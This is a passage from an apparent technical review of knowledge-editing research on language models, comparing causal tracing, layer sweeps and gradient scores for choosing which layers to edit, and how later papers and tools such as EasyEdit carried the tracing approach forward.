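The explanations so far assume that attention picks up whatever an edit writes at the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined that step in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as their motivation.

One experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens for several layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the model first brings the relation to the end of the prompt and then collects information from the subject.

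Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into scores for each word in the model's vocabulary and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

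The subject's vector therefore gathers many facts, and the model still has to extract the right one. When information moved from the subject to the end of the prompt, the right answer ranked on average only about thousandth among the words favored by the subject's vector, but first among those favored by what attention added at the end. Attention extracted the answer this way in 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

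In the ROME paper's account, by contrast, attention only copies a fact that the middle MLPs have already looked up. If Geva and colleagues are right, a fact depends on many early MLPs, which enrich the subject's representation, and on attention heads, which select the answer and sometimes hold part of the association themselves. Tracing MLP outputs then captures only part of this process, and the fact may not be stored in any single layer.

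Staged recall also predicts that early edits should work better than late ones. An early edit changes the subject's vector before later MLPs and all the extracting heads use it, so the new fact should carry over to prompts with different wordings. An edit to GPT-J at layer 25 has only three attention layers left to carry it to the end of the prompt, and most extraction has probably already happened. A strong enough vector can still change the answer for the prompt used in the search, but it is less likely to work for others. This would explain why late edits have high rewrite scores and poor paraphrase scores. The heads that hold their own links between subjects and answers could also explain how the old answer returned in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, whose results also point to heads in later layers.

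Geva and colleagues did not edit any weights, so the connection to editing is inferred from how the unedited model behaves. Converting vectors to words is an approximation, which they say is least accurate in early layers. Besides removing facts about a name, zeroing ten early MLPs may damage the model's ability to recognize the name.

Models may differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) supports the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Yet Xie and colleagues report that most of the editors they tried, which include ROME and MEMIT, scored well on the usual measures in three models, two of them from the Qwen family. If both findings hold for the same Qwen models, this would be another case of edits working outside the components where recall seems to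 happen.

### Experiments that would separate them

Several of these explanations can be true together. In staged recall, attention collects information from the last subject token over a long stretch of layers. The dormant-pathway argument explains how any MLP before or within that stretch can supply a new vector without having held the fact, and overriding explains why that vector outweighs the other layers' contributions. The interchangeable-layers conjecture is compatible with these explanations if it means only that any middle layer can be made to hold a fact. The stronger version, that the layers are equally good, conflicts with the paraphrase results and with a recall process in which order matters.

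Limiting the strength of edits could help separate these explanations. For each fact and layer, a researcher could find the smallest change to the MLP's output that makes the new answer overtake the old one. This could reveal differences between layers even when all their edits reach a rewrite score of 0.99, because the changes needed may differ greatly in size. If the traced layer holds much of the fact, the required change should be smallest there, since the edit removes the old contribution as well as adding a new one. Tracing would then have found a real difference between layers that full-strength edits obscure. If the required change is about the same across the middle layers, either the fact is spread thinly over many of them or its location doesn't matter. Comparing paraphrase scores for edits of equal size would then show whether the layers are interchangeable.

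Blocking attention in an edited model would test the dormant-pathway account. Before an edit, "Seattle" depends on the last token attending to the subject within a certain range of layers, and blocking that attention sharply lowers its probability. After an edit at layer 5, a researcher could block the same range and see whether the probability of "Paris" drops as sharply. If it does, the model extracts the new fact in its normal way, and the edit changes only what it extracts. If "Paris" survives that block but not a block at other layers, the edit makes the model use a route that it didn't use for the original fact.

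## How editing methods have chosen layers since 2023

Researchers have known since 2023 that causal tracing of an individual fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Most who edit MLP weights have used the same layer, or the same block of neighboring layers, for every fact in a given model. Some copy the layers from an earlier paper, while others choose them by tracing each new model, testing edits at many layers, or computing a score from gradients.

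In a rough comparison of published figures for GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME has used since 2022 gives better edits than the layers identified by a newer trace or the gradient score. The gaps are usually a few percentage points, but they are larger when the new answer is a whole sentence. Layer numbers below start at 0, as in most of these papers, so layer 47 is the last one in GPT-2 XL.

### Copying layers from an earlier paper

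The easiest option is to reuse the settings of Meng and colleagues. MEMIT edits layers 17 to 22 of GPT-2 XL and layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and *Moir* still lists these ranges. Gupta and colleagues list layer 17 for single edits to GPT-2 XL.

Copying an earlier choice of layers only works if it was made for the same model, because layers that suit one model may not suit another of the same size. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that earlier defaults did not transfer reliably between them. The best block of four layers was 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3 and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5.

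### Tracing each new model

The researchers behind *Moir* edited three newer models, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and traced each of them to choose its layers:

1. They traced 100 CounterFact prompts with the noise level of the ROME paper.
2. They kept the prompts on which the noise lowered the right answer's probability by more than 0.01.
3. They averaged the tracing effect of whole vectors at the last subject token for each layer.
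4. They chose the block of neighboring layers whose effects had the largest sum.

The paper's text describes blocks of seven layers, but every range it lists contains six. The team also traced the base version of each model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant.

| Model | Usable prompts | Peak layer | Block with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 52 | 11 | 8–13 |
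| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 51 | 12 | 9–14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62 | 4 | 2–7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58 | 4 | 3–8 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 48 | 8 | 6–11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41 | 14 | 12–17 |

The filter removed about half of the prompts, and some of the layer choices were close. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the effects at layers 3 to 8 add up to 1.493, against 1.472 for layers 2 to 7. Using a few different prompts could have moved the chosen block by one layer, though that probably matters little for editing.

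Qwen3 is harder to interpret because its block moved from layers 6–11 to layers 12–17 after assistant training. Either that training changed where the model recalls facts, or the trace is too unstable to show where that happens. The base model's curve is nearly flat, with effects between 0.62 and 0.83 at ten of the layers from 4 to 16, so its peak means little. The trained model has a clearer peak, with an effect of 1.11. An effect above 1 means that restoring the vector raised the right answer's probability by more than the noise had lowered it.

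The procedure also restores whole hidden-state vectors rather than MLP outputs. The block of layers where restoration has the largest effect may therefore lie somewhat above the MLPs that supplied the information, but the editing methods change the MLPs inside that block.

None of this affects the main result of *Moir*, which is not about layers. The paper tests two versions each of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later editor that restricts each change to protect old facts. Both versions edit the same layers and differ only in the text used to estimate C, the table of how stored keys overlap. The results therefore can't show whether the traced blocks were good choices.

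### Different layers for different forms of a rule

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used tracing to split one edit between two places. It edits rules from mathematics and physics, each with a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a+b). The description must then refer to the square root of the sum, and an example with 16 and 9 must give √(16+9) = 5.

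They traced the three forms separately in four models. Formulas and descriptions peaked at about the same layers, and instances peaked later.

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | about 3–5 | 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

Their editor applies MEMIT's least-squares update to each group of layers. The early group gets the keys and values for formulas and descriptions, and the middle group gets those for instances. On average over the four models, it beat the strongest competitor by 13.91 percentage points at applying the edited rule to numbers and by 50.19 points at keeping all three forms consistent. In LLaMA-3 8B, it was weaker than some competitors at the basic task of producing the new answer.

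The gains show that the whole method works on rules, but not how much of the benefit comes from the choice of layers. The new method also updated formulas and descriptions together, whereas ROME and MEMIT edited each form independently. Running the two updates with the layer groups swapped would isolate the effect of location.

The traces leave some doubt about where the three forms are stored. Their peaks come in the same order in all four models, which is unlikely to be chance, but the forms have different prompts and end in different kinds of answer (a symbolic expression, a short phrase and a number). *KnowledgeDebugger* found that rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower could move the traced layer by eight, and the peaks for formulas and instances in GPT-J are only slightly farther apart than that. The averages also rest on 200 rules, because Wang and colleagues made their 1,000 tracing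 samples per form by copying and shuffling the prompts.

### Trying out edits at many layers

Researchers can find where edits work by making them at different layers and comparing the results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses this approach on the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream and on two ordinary models of matching size. The researchers moved a four-layer window through each model one layer at a time and used MEMIT to insert 500 CounterFact facts at each position. They ranked the windows by how often the edited model wrote the new answer after the original prompt, ranked them again by how often it did so after paraphrases, and chose the window with the best sum of ranks.

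They left the neighborhood test out of the ranking because the windows that best preserved answers about similar subjects tended to be those where the edit had not fully worked.

The chosen windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA-3, 4–7 in LLaDA, 7–10 in Qwen2.5 and 4–7 in Dream. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, but its best window was three layers earlier.

The rank correlations of 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream come from the same sweep, and they ignore the size of the differences between windows. In Dream, edits worked well over a wide range of layers, so the order of the windows within that range may be mostly noise. The low correlation is evidence that tracing doesn't find the limits of the range where edits work, but not that a user who followed the trace would have chosen a bad layer.

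In a smaller sweep on three more diffusion models, with 100 facts each, the results varied little across the sweep. Each cell gives the success rate on the original prompt, then on paraphrases.

| Edited layers | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.89, 0.48 | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.41 |
| 2–5 | 0.95, 0.57 | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.81, 0.46 |
| 4–7 | 0.95, 0.59 | 0.94, 0.58 | 0.84, 0.51 |
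| 6–9 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.91, 0.47 | 0.91, 0.52 |
| 8–11 | 0.94, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.42 | 0.89, 0.39 |

In LLaDA-1.5, four of the five windows score within a point of each other on the original prompt. The windows differ more on paraphrases, as they did for ROME in GPT-J. With only 100 facts, though, a difference of a few points between neighboring windows could easily be chance.

The same experiments also compared edits at different tokens, which the 2023 regressions did not. In all three models, edits worked best at the last subject token. In DiffuGPT-m, the smallest of the three, the trace was strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 91% at the last. Tracing can therefore point to the wrong token as well as the wrong layer, although it pointed to the wrong token in only one of these models.

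Measuring directly which layer works best requires no theory of where facts are stored, but the result depends on the facts used in the sweep. Nearly all CounterFact answers are a single token, and the best layer for these may not be the best for longer answers.

### How much a fixed layer loses

In the most thorough sweep, Datta and colleagues edited every test fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME. This let them compare the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. They define golden layers as fixed layers that, when used for every fact in a test set, perform about as well in aggregate as editing each fact at its own best layer. They set no threshold for "about as well".

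Their main measure is rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model ranks first given the answer's preceding tokens. An edit that gets half of a long answer's tokens right scores 0.5. Partial credit matters for WikiBio, a dataset where the new answer can be a sentence from a biography, such as one naming a writer's best-known novel and the awards it won. Rewrite accuracy differs from both the rewrite score of Hase and colleagues and the cruder count in the ROME paper.

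The table gives rewrite accuracy at the best fixed layer, then at the best layer for each fact.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.967, 0.969 | 0.976, 1.000 |
| CounterFact | 0.987, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| WikiRecent | 0.989, 0.997 | 0.979, 0.990 | 0.979, 0.999 |
| WikiBio | 0.826, 0.890 | 0.991, 1.000 | 0.854, 0.930 |

Outside WikiBio, choosing the layer separately for each fact would add at most about 0.02. On WikiBio it would add 0.064 in GPT-2 XL and 0.076 in Gemma 3. A real method would gain less, because the per-fact column comes from trying every layer and keeping the best result, while a real method would have to predict the best layer and would sometimes be wrong.

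Datta and colleagues also tested the gaps for significance, and their table shows a significant difference in nine of fifteen combinations of model and dataset. These tests are much less informative than the size of the gaps, because a fact's best layer can never score lower than a fixed layer on that fact.

Users also can't know beforehand which fixed layer will work best on a test set. The researchers therefore chose the layer using about 10% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. This lowered rewrite accuracy by less than 0.01 on average across the fifteen combinations. The largest drop was 0.044, on zsRE in Gemma 3.

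The data look more like a plateau across layers than a peak at one "golden layer." Several layers often had identical scores, and in those cases the paper's WikiRecent results report the first. In Llama 2, the layers with the highest rewrite accuracy on the five datasets were 10, 13, 12, 19 and 4, and all of them scored above 0.96. The claim that most facts share the same best layer also needs caution, because a fact that can be edited perfectly at any of thirty layers has no single best layer.

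### The best layer for what

The best fixed layer also depends on the measure. In GPT-2 XL it varies as follows.

| Measure | Best layer on zsRE | Best layer on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite accuracy | 19 | 18 |
| Paraphrases | 17 | 18 |
| Unrelated or neighboring facts unchanged | 47 | 47 |
| Consequences of the new fact | 29 | 15 |
| Average of all four | 16 | 16 |

ROME edits at the last layer score best at leaving other facts unchanged because they do almost nothing. A combined score that averages several measures can therefore favor late layers if it leaves out a measure on which late edits do poorly. WikiBio has no paraphrase test, and its best layer by the combined score in GPT-2 XL is layer 37, far above the usual range. Someone who chose layers by this score might get edits that work only for the wording of the original prompt.

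In Gemma 3, edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at layer 40, close to the end of the model, on both zsRE and CounterFact. In GPT-J, by contrast, Hase and colleagues found that late edits carried over poorly to paraphrases. This is another reason not to apply a rule about depth from one model to another.

### A score from two gradients

Editing every fact at every layer takes a lot of compute, so Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis, which estimates a good layer without making any edits. It needs a sample of facts and, for each one, the model's old answer and the new answer the user wants.

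The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. For fact i and layer L, let g be the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to that layer's MLP weights, and g′ the gradient of the loss on the new answer. The score for the layer is

φ(L) = Σᵢ gᵢ(L) · gᵢ′(L)

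where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The layer with the highest score is the one to edit. The score is high where both gradients are large and point in a similar direction.

An invented example with one fact, three layers and two weights per layer shows the difference from using the new answer alone.

| Layer | g (old answer) | g′ (new answer) | Score φ | Length of g′ |
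|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 4.0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 6 | 2.8 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Layer A has two large gradients, but they are for different weights, so it scores zero. Layer C is the most sensitive to the new answer, but its weights hardly affect the old one, so layer B scores highest.

In practice, the researchers first discard layers with outlier scores, using a standard rule based on the interquartile range. This rule can remove the layer with the highest score. Its cutoff was stricter for two of the editing tasks than for the others, so the method still needs some tuning.

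Two earlier studies motivate the formula. One group found that fine-tuning the weights with the largest gradients on a memorized passage makes a model forget it, which suggests looking for layers with large gradients on the old answer. Another group proposed fine-tuning the layers with the largest gradients on a new task, because they may carry the most information about it.

Datta and colleagues also give a formal argument. Suppose an edit to layer L has to lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount δ. The smallest change in weights that does this is a step along g′, with length

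δ / ‖g′‖

where ‖g′‖ is the length of g′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score φ is at most ‖g‖ × ‖g′‖. If G is the largest ‖g‖ in any layer, then ‖g′‖ is at least φ / G, and the required change has a length of at most δG / φ. A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough, and small changes should do less damage elsewhere.

The guarantee holds, but it gives no reason to include the old answer in the formula. The exact length of the smallest change depends only on ‖g′‖, which the method has to compute anyway. If the aim were to find the layer that needs the smallest change, the right choice in the example would be layer C. The argument also assumes a tiny step along the gradient, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change that can be large.

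On WikiBio, the researchers compared the full score with a version that uses only ‖g′‖, which leaves out the old answer. The two versions gave identical results in Llama 2 and Gemma 3. In GPT-2 XL, including the old answer raised rewrite accuracy from 0.406 to 0.748. The lower figure matches that of SaLEM, an earlier gradient method that also uses only the new answer.

### Gradient scores, traces and an old default

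Datta and colleagues choose layers by gradient score and by causal tracing, using the 10% sample for both, and compare the results on the same facts. With R-ROME in GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen by gradient score gave higher rewrite accuracy than the traced layers on every dataset in the table below. On WikiBio, accuracy was 0.748 with the gradient score and 0.689 with tracing.

Layer 17, ROME's old default, was the best layer on the WikiRecent sample. The researchers report how each sample's best layer performs on the other datasets, so their results also show how the old default would have done there.

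| Dataset | Traced layer | Gradient layer | Layer 17 | Best fixed layer | Best per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CounterFact | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| WikiRecent | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| WikiBio | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.890 |

Layer 17 outperformed both newer choices on all four datasets and came close to the best fixed layer. It was also the best layer for paraphrases on zsRE, scoring 0.884, compared with 0.815 for the gradient layer and 0.747 for the traced layer.

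The default layer also came from a trace, so the results in the traced column need explaining. The new trace on WikiBio probably peaked at layer 6, because the fluency score at the traced layer, 0.8927, is identical to the score at layer 6. The gradient score probably chose layer 12, since the accuracy at its chosen layer, 0.7484, is identical to the accuracy at layer 12. Accuracy on WikiBio is higher at deeper layers, reaching 0.781 at layer 15, 0.802 at layer 16, 0.819 at layer 17 and 0.826 at layer 19. The gradient score seems to have improved on the trace by choosing a deeper layer, but one that was still too shallow.

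Meng and colleagues found a peak at layers 15 to 18 by averaging tracing results over 1,000 short factual prompts. The WikiBio sample had only about 30 facts, with much longer texts. These differences alone may explain the different result, so the WikiBio experiment is a weak test of averaged tracing in general. It does show the risk of repeating the tracing on a small sample when a model already has a default layer that works.

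### Tracing against a random layer

An appendix to the same paper compares tracing with picking a layer at random. The random score is the mean for three layers drawn from the whole model. The table averages four zsRE measures: rewrite accuracy, paraphrases, unrelated questions and consequences of the new fact.

| Layer choice | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
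| Traced | 0.789 | 0.855 | 0.751 |
| Gradient score | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed layer | 0.829 | 0.865 | 0.826 |

These plain averages agree with the paper's overall scores for Llama 2 and Gemma 3. For GPT-2 XL, the appendix gives lower overall scores (0.635 for random layers, 0.694 for tracing and 0.711 for the gradient score), which don't match the averages of the four measures beside them, but the three methods rank in the same order.

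Layers chosen by tracing beat the random layers in all three models, by 0.044 on average. The gradient score added another 0.019. So an averaged trace carries useful information about which layers suit a model.

Three random layers are a small sample, though, and a single very late layer among them could lower their mean. The results also varied by measure. In Gemma 3, the random layers did better than the traced one on paraphrases (0.769 against 0.704), but the traced layer did much better on unrelated questions (0.942 against 0.799).

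Choosing layers by gradient score doesn't always give the best results either. With the editor EMMET on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, the traced layer had an overall score of 0.692, against 0.671 for the gradient layer. On WikiRecent in the same model, SaLEM came first with all three editors. In a test on long, free-form answers, the gradient layer had the lowest overall score of the three methods in Gemma 3. Datta and colleagues report a modest average gain of 1.94% in overall score over tracing for GPT-2 XL.

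The stronger argument for the gradient score is speed. It ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took as long as the full search. That agrees with the timings of Hase and colleagues, and it leaves little reason to trace a model just to choose a layer, since a user with time to run the trace could measure the edits directly.

### What the choice of layer is worth

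For short answers in the models tested, using any reasonable middle layer instead of the best layer for each fact lowers rewrite accuracy by perhaps one to four points. The choice of layer matters more for paraphrases, where the gap between the traced layer and layer 17 on zsRE was 14 points, and for sentence-length answers, where the gap on WikiBio was 13 points.

The sample used to choose a layer matters more when the edits are long. When Datta and colleagues tested layers chosen on one dataset against the others, rewrite accuracy fell by only 0.018 on average. But in Llama 2, the best layer on a sample from CounterFact, the usual test set for editing, scored 0.840 on WikiBio, where the edits are long, while the layer chosen on WikiBio itself scored 0.984. In Gemma 3 the scores were 0.681 and 0.852. About 30 WikiBio facts were enough to find a much better layer.

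Other parts of an editor can matter far more than the choice of layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the success rate of MEMIT's edits in LLaDA fell from 0.92 for one-token answers to 0.27 for four-token answers. The model fills in a long answer step by step, but the search for the new value had covered only the fully blank answer. Including partly filled answers in the search raised the rate to 0.73 without changing the edited layers.

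*Moir* reports an even larger difference, this time in damage to the rest of the model. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits made in one batch, Qwen3 8B solved 10.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when the editor estimated C from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when it estimated C from text the model had generated itself. The unedited model solved 88.2%. Both edited versions were changed in the same six layers.

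## How later papers cited the result, and what shared code carried forward

Causal tracing stayed in use after the 2023 result. Among thirteen papers on knowledge editing from 2023 to 2026, seven use it to justify which layers they edit. At least three of the thirteen cite Hase and colleagues, and two of those describe the finding.

The thirteen papers all propose, collect or test ways of changing what a language model has learned, and all explain how they chose the weights to change. They are a small convenience sample, and seven date from 2026. The sample leaves out papers that use a default layer without comment, which may be common. The last column of the table below has entries only for the four papers whose text or reference list settles the question. A dash means the question is open, so the table can't be used to calculate a citation rate.

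### Papers that still rely on tracing

*Moir* traced three newer model families and chose its edit layers directly from the results. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing*, the 2026 method for editing mathematical and physical rules, traced formulas and worked examples separately to decide which layers to edit for each.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) ran a trace on a two-layer toy model to check the assumptions behind ROME, MEMIT and two later editors. The first layer's MLP scored higher, so the researchers edited there, and they took the result as agreement with the findings in GPT models. This agreement is weak evidence, since choosing one of the two layers at random would produce it half the time.

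Two papers combined tracing with tests of the edits themselves. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), which adapts MEMIT to everyday knowledge, tuned the choice of edit layers by searching among the windows that tracing suggested. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to find out which internal features carry the fact. Its researchers repeated the original tracing experiments and chose layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most. They also ran MEMIT on the same 1,000 CounterFact records in eight candidate bands of layers, a check that doesn't depend on the trace being right.

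The other two papers in this group show how a traced layer becomes a default. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers many editors through one interface, with preset layers for ROME and MEMIT that come from traces. *CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) tests editors on up to 200 successive edits, drawn from a new dataset of 900 changes to household knowledge, such as a butter knife now used as a screwdriver. Reddy and Kuo often relied on default settings from libraries such as EasyEdit, and they describe the layers for ROME and MEMIT as "identified via causal tracing or related analyses". Most of their tests used a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, but the ROME and MEMIT papers based their layer recommendations on traces of GPT-style models, so those recommendations don't automatically apply to the Llama model.

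### Papers that choose another way

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits selected neurons instead of whole layers. It criticizes editors that use tracing for often changing answers about similar but unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues raised a different objection, so a paper can abandon tracing without drawing on their 2023 result.

*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) scores individual weights by their gradients. Scoring every weight for every fact often took longer than the editing, so the researchers tried computing the scores from only a quarter of the facts. The edits were about as successful and did less damage to unrelated answers. The researchers suggest that similar facts may be stored in similar places. But the results would look the same if editing worked about equally well in many places, so the experiment doesn't show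 whether the facts share a location.

*HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to pick layers for each fact. On zsRE questions in Llama 3 8B, it did better than choosing layers at random. This is a weak comparison, because Datta and colleagues found that one well-chosen fixed layer usually works almost as well as the best layer for each fact. Their method and the direct tests in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also don't rely on tracing.

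*KnowledgeDebugger* changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL by running ROME at layer 17, the EasyEdit default, although its own trace of the prompt pointed to layer 7. It reports that editing layer 7 gives similar results.

| Paper | How it chose where to edit | Justified by tracing? | Cites the 2023 study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (EasyEdit, 2023) | Traces for ROME and MEMIT, other rules for other editors | Yes | Yes, in a list |
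| *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) | Traces, then a search | Yes | – |
| *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) | Trace of a toy model | Yes | – |
| *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) | Gradient scores for weights | No | – |
| *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) | Selected neurons | No | – |
| Reddy and Kuo (2025) | Library defaults and original papers | Yes | – |
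| Datta and colleagues (2026) | Gradient scores for layers | No | Yes, describes the finding |
| *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing* (2026) | Separate traces for each form of a rule | Yes | – |
| *HiEdit* (2026) | Reinforcement learning | No | – |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) | Edits at many layers | No | – |
| *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) | EasyEdit default | No | Yes, describes the finding |
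| *Moir* (2026) | Traces of each model | Yes | No |
| *Circuit-Diff* (2026) | Trace, then edits in eight bands | Yes | – |

### What the citing papers make of it

Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 study as one of eleven works in a sentence about the "remarkable progress" of knowledge editing, without mentioning what it found. Their appendix says that they follow the ROME paper in using tracing to find the layer that recalls facts. Their paper adds to the study's citation count, but the study's finding had no visible effect on the toolkit's choice of layers.

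Datta and colleagues accurately report that tracing scores often correlate poorly with edit success, and they use this to motivate a new way of choosing layers. They also cite "follow-up work" that confirms the finding in more models and settings. That work is Peter Hase's own 2024 doctoral thesis, so it isn't an independent replication.

They also cite the study for the claim that the choice of layer strongly affects the outcome. Their own sweep over every layer of three models is better evidence for this than the 2023 data, in which the last layer accounts for nearly all of the effect of layer choice on ROME's rewrite score in GPT-J.

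*KnowledgeDebugger* summarizes the result in a slightly stronger form, saying that the layer where an edit works best is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether facts with stronger traces at a given layer are easier to edit there.

*Moir* does not cite the study, though it argues that editing research should re-examine the proxies inherited from earlier work. The proxy it questions is the Wikipedia text used to estimate C, and it still uses tracing to choose layers.

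Outside the thirteen editing papers, researchers who study how models recall facts took up the finding quickly. Geva and colleagues cited it as a motivation for their 2023 work on recall in stages, and Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism for it the same year. Both treated the result as a puzzle about how models work, while most people who build editors only need to find a layer where edits succeed.

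Anyone doing a full citation analysis would have to read each citation in context, because a count alone would treat the list in EasyEdit and the discussion by Datta and colleagues as equal. They would also need to search for several titles. The citation file in Google's code repository for the study gives the title as "Locate Then Edit?", while the repository's front page and the NeurIPS program use "Does Localization Inform Editing?" with different subtitles.

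In one index of open-source projects, the repository had 61 stars, 7 forks (copies that other people made to work on), and no changes in the past year. These figures suggest few people built directly on the code, but many readers of a paper never use its code. Datta and colleagues say tracing has become "a widely adopted standard", which is an informed opinion, but they are proposing a replacement.

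### EasyEdit's preset layers

To change a fact with EasyEdit, a user loads a settings file for the model, supplies a prompt and a new answer, and calls an edit function, which returns the edited model and its test scores. The settings file includes the layer to edit, which users can change but don't have to think about.

The table gives the presets for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, and the toolkit's results on zsRE. The scores are percentages for the edited question, its rewordings, and unrelated questions whose answers should not change.

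| Editor | Preset layers | Basis for the preset | Edited question | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5 | Causal tracing | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 |
| MEMIT | 4–8 | Causal tracing | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5 | Same layer as ROME | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 |
| MEND | 29–31 | Convention | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| GRACE | 27 | Trial edits | 99.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 |

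MEND trains a separate network to compute weight changes. It edits the very end of the model and does slightly better than ROME on the edited questions and their rewordings. This fits the 2023 finding that edits can work far from the traced layers, although MEND and ROME differ in much more than which layers they edit. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate store attached to one layer, and these edits almost never carry over to rewordings.

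Wang and colleagues call EasyEdit's settings "optimal hyperparameters", but for ROME's layer their appendix relies on a trace and doesn't compare edits at different layers. In the later sweep by Datta and colleagues, editing at the best fixed layer in Llama 2 gave a rewrite accuracy of 96.7% on zsRE, about four points above EasyEdit's ROME result. Part of that gap may come from Datta and colleagues using a corrected version of ROME and different test questions.

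A preset made for one editor can also distort a comparison with another. EasyEdit ran constrained fine-tuning at the layer chosen for ROME, and Wang and colleagues concluded from its low score that the method isn't an effective way to edit. But Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for constrained fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and chose layer 0 in both. The method might have done better in Llama 2 at a layer chosen for it.

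Saving time is a good reason to accept a preset layer. In EasyEdit's timings, ten ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 188 seconds. At that rate, trying 50 facts at each of 32 layers would take more than eight hours. Saving time explains why people reuse layers, but not why they run new traces, which can take as long as testing the edits.

### Code and data that both sides shared

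Much of this work builds on the software that Meng and colleagues released with ROME and MEMIT. EasyEdit's developers thank the makers of the ROME library. Google's repository for the critical study is built on the MEMIT code and includes third-party code for MEND and for an editor that changes single neurons.

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing with largely the same software, data and default layer as the people who had proposed that link. This makes the negative result more convincing, because a poor reimplementation of ROME can't easily explain it. But shared code can spread mistakes. The fault that researchers found in the ROME implementation in 2024 could affect any project that had copied that code.

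CounterFact spread in the same way. *Moir* and *Circuit-Diff* both use it to choose layers. Nearly all of its answers are a single token, for which many layers work about equally well, so a team that tests only on CounterFact will rarely see a mediocre choice of layer lower its scores.

In the acknowledgments of their 2023 paper, Hase and colleagues thank Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of ROME's authors, for discussions of the methods and the conclusions. This is the clearest sign of how the makers of ROME and MEMIT responded to the paper, but it doesn't show whether Meng and Bau agreed with it.

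Both editing papers first appeared in 2022, before the critical study, so their claims that edits confirm the causal analysis are not replies to it. The ROME paper's conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact fits the critical study's result fairly well. Someone who held that view could accept that tracing doesn't identify the best layer for each fact and still use an averaged trace to find the middle layers.

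### Why tracing stayed in use

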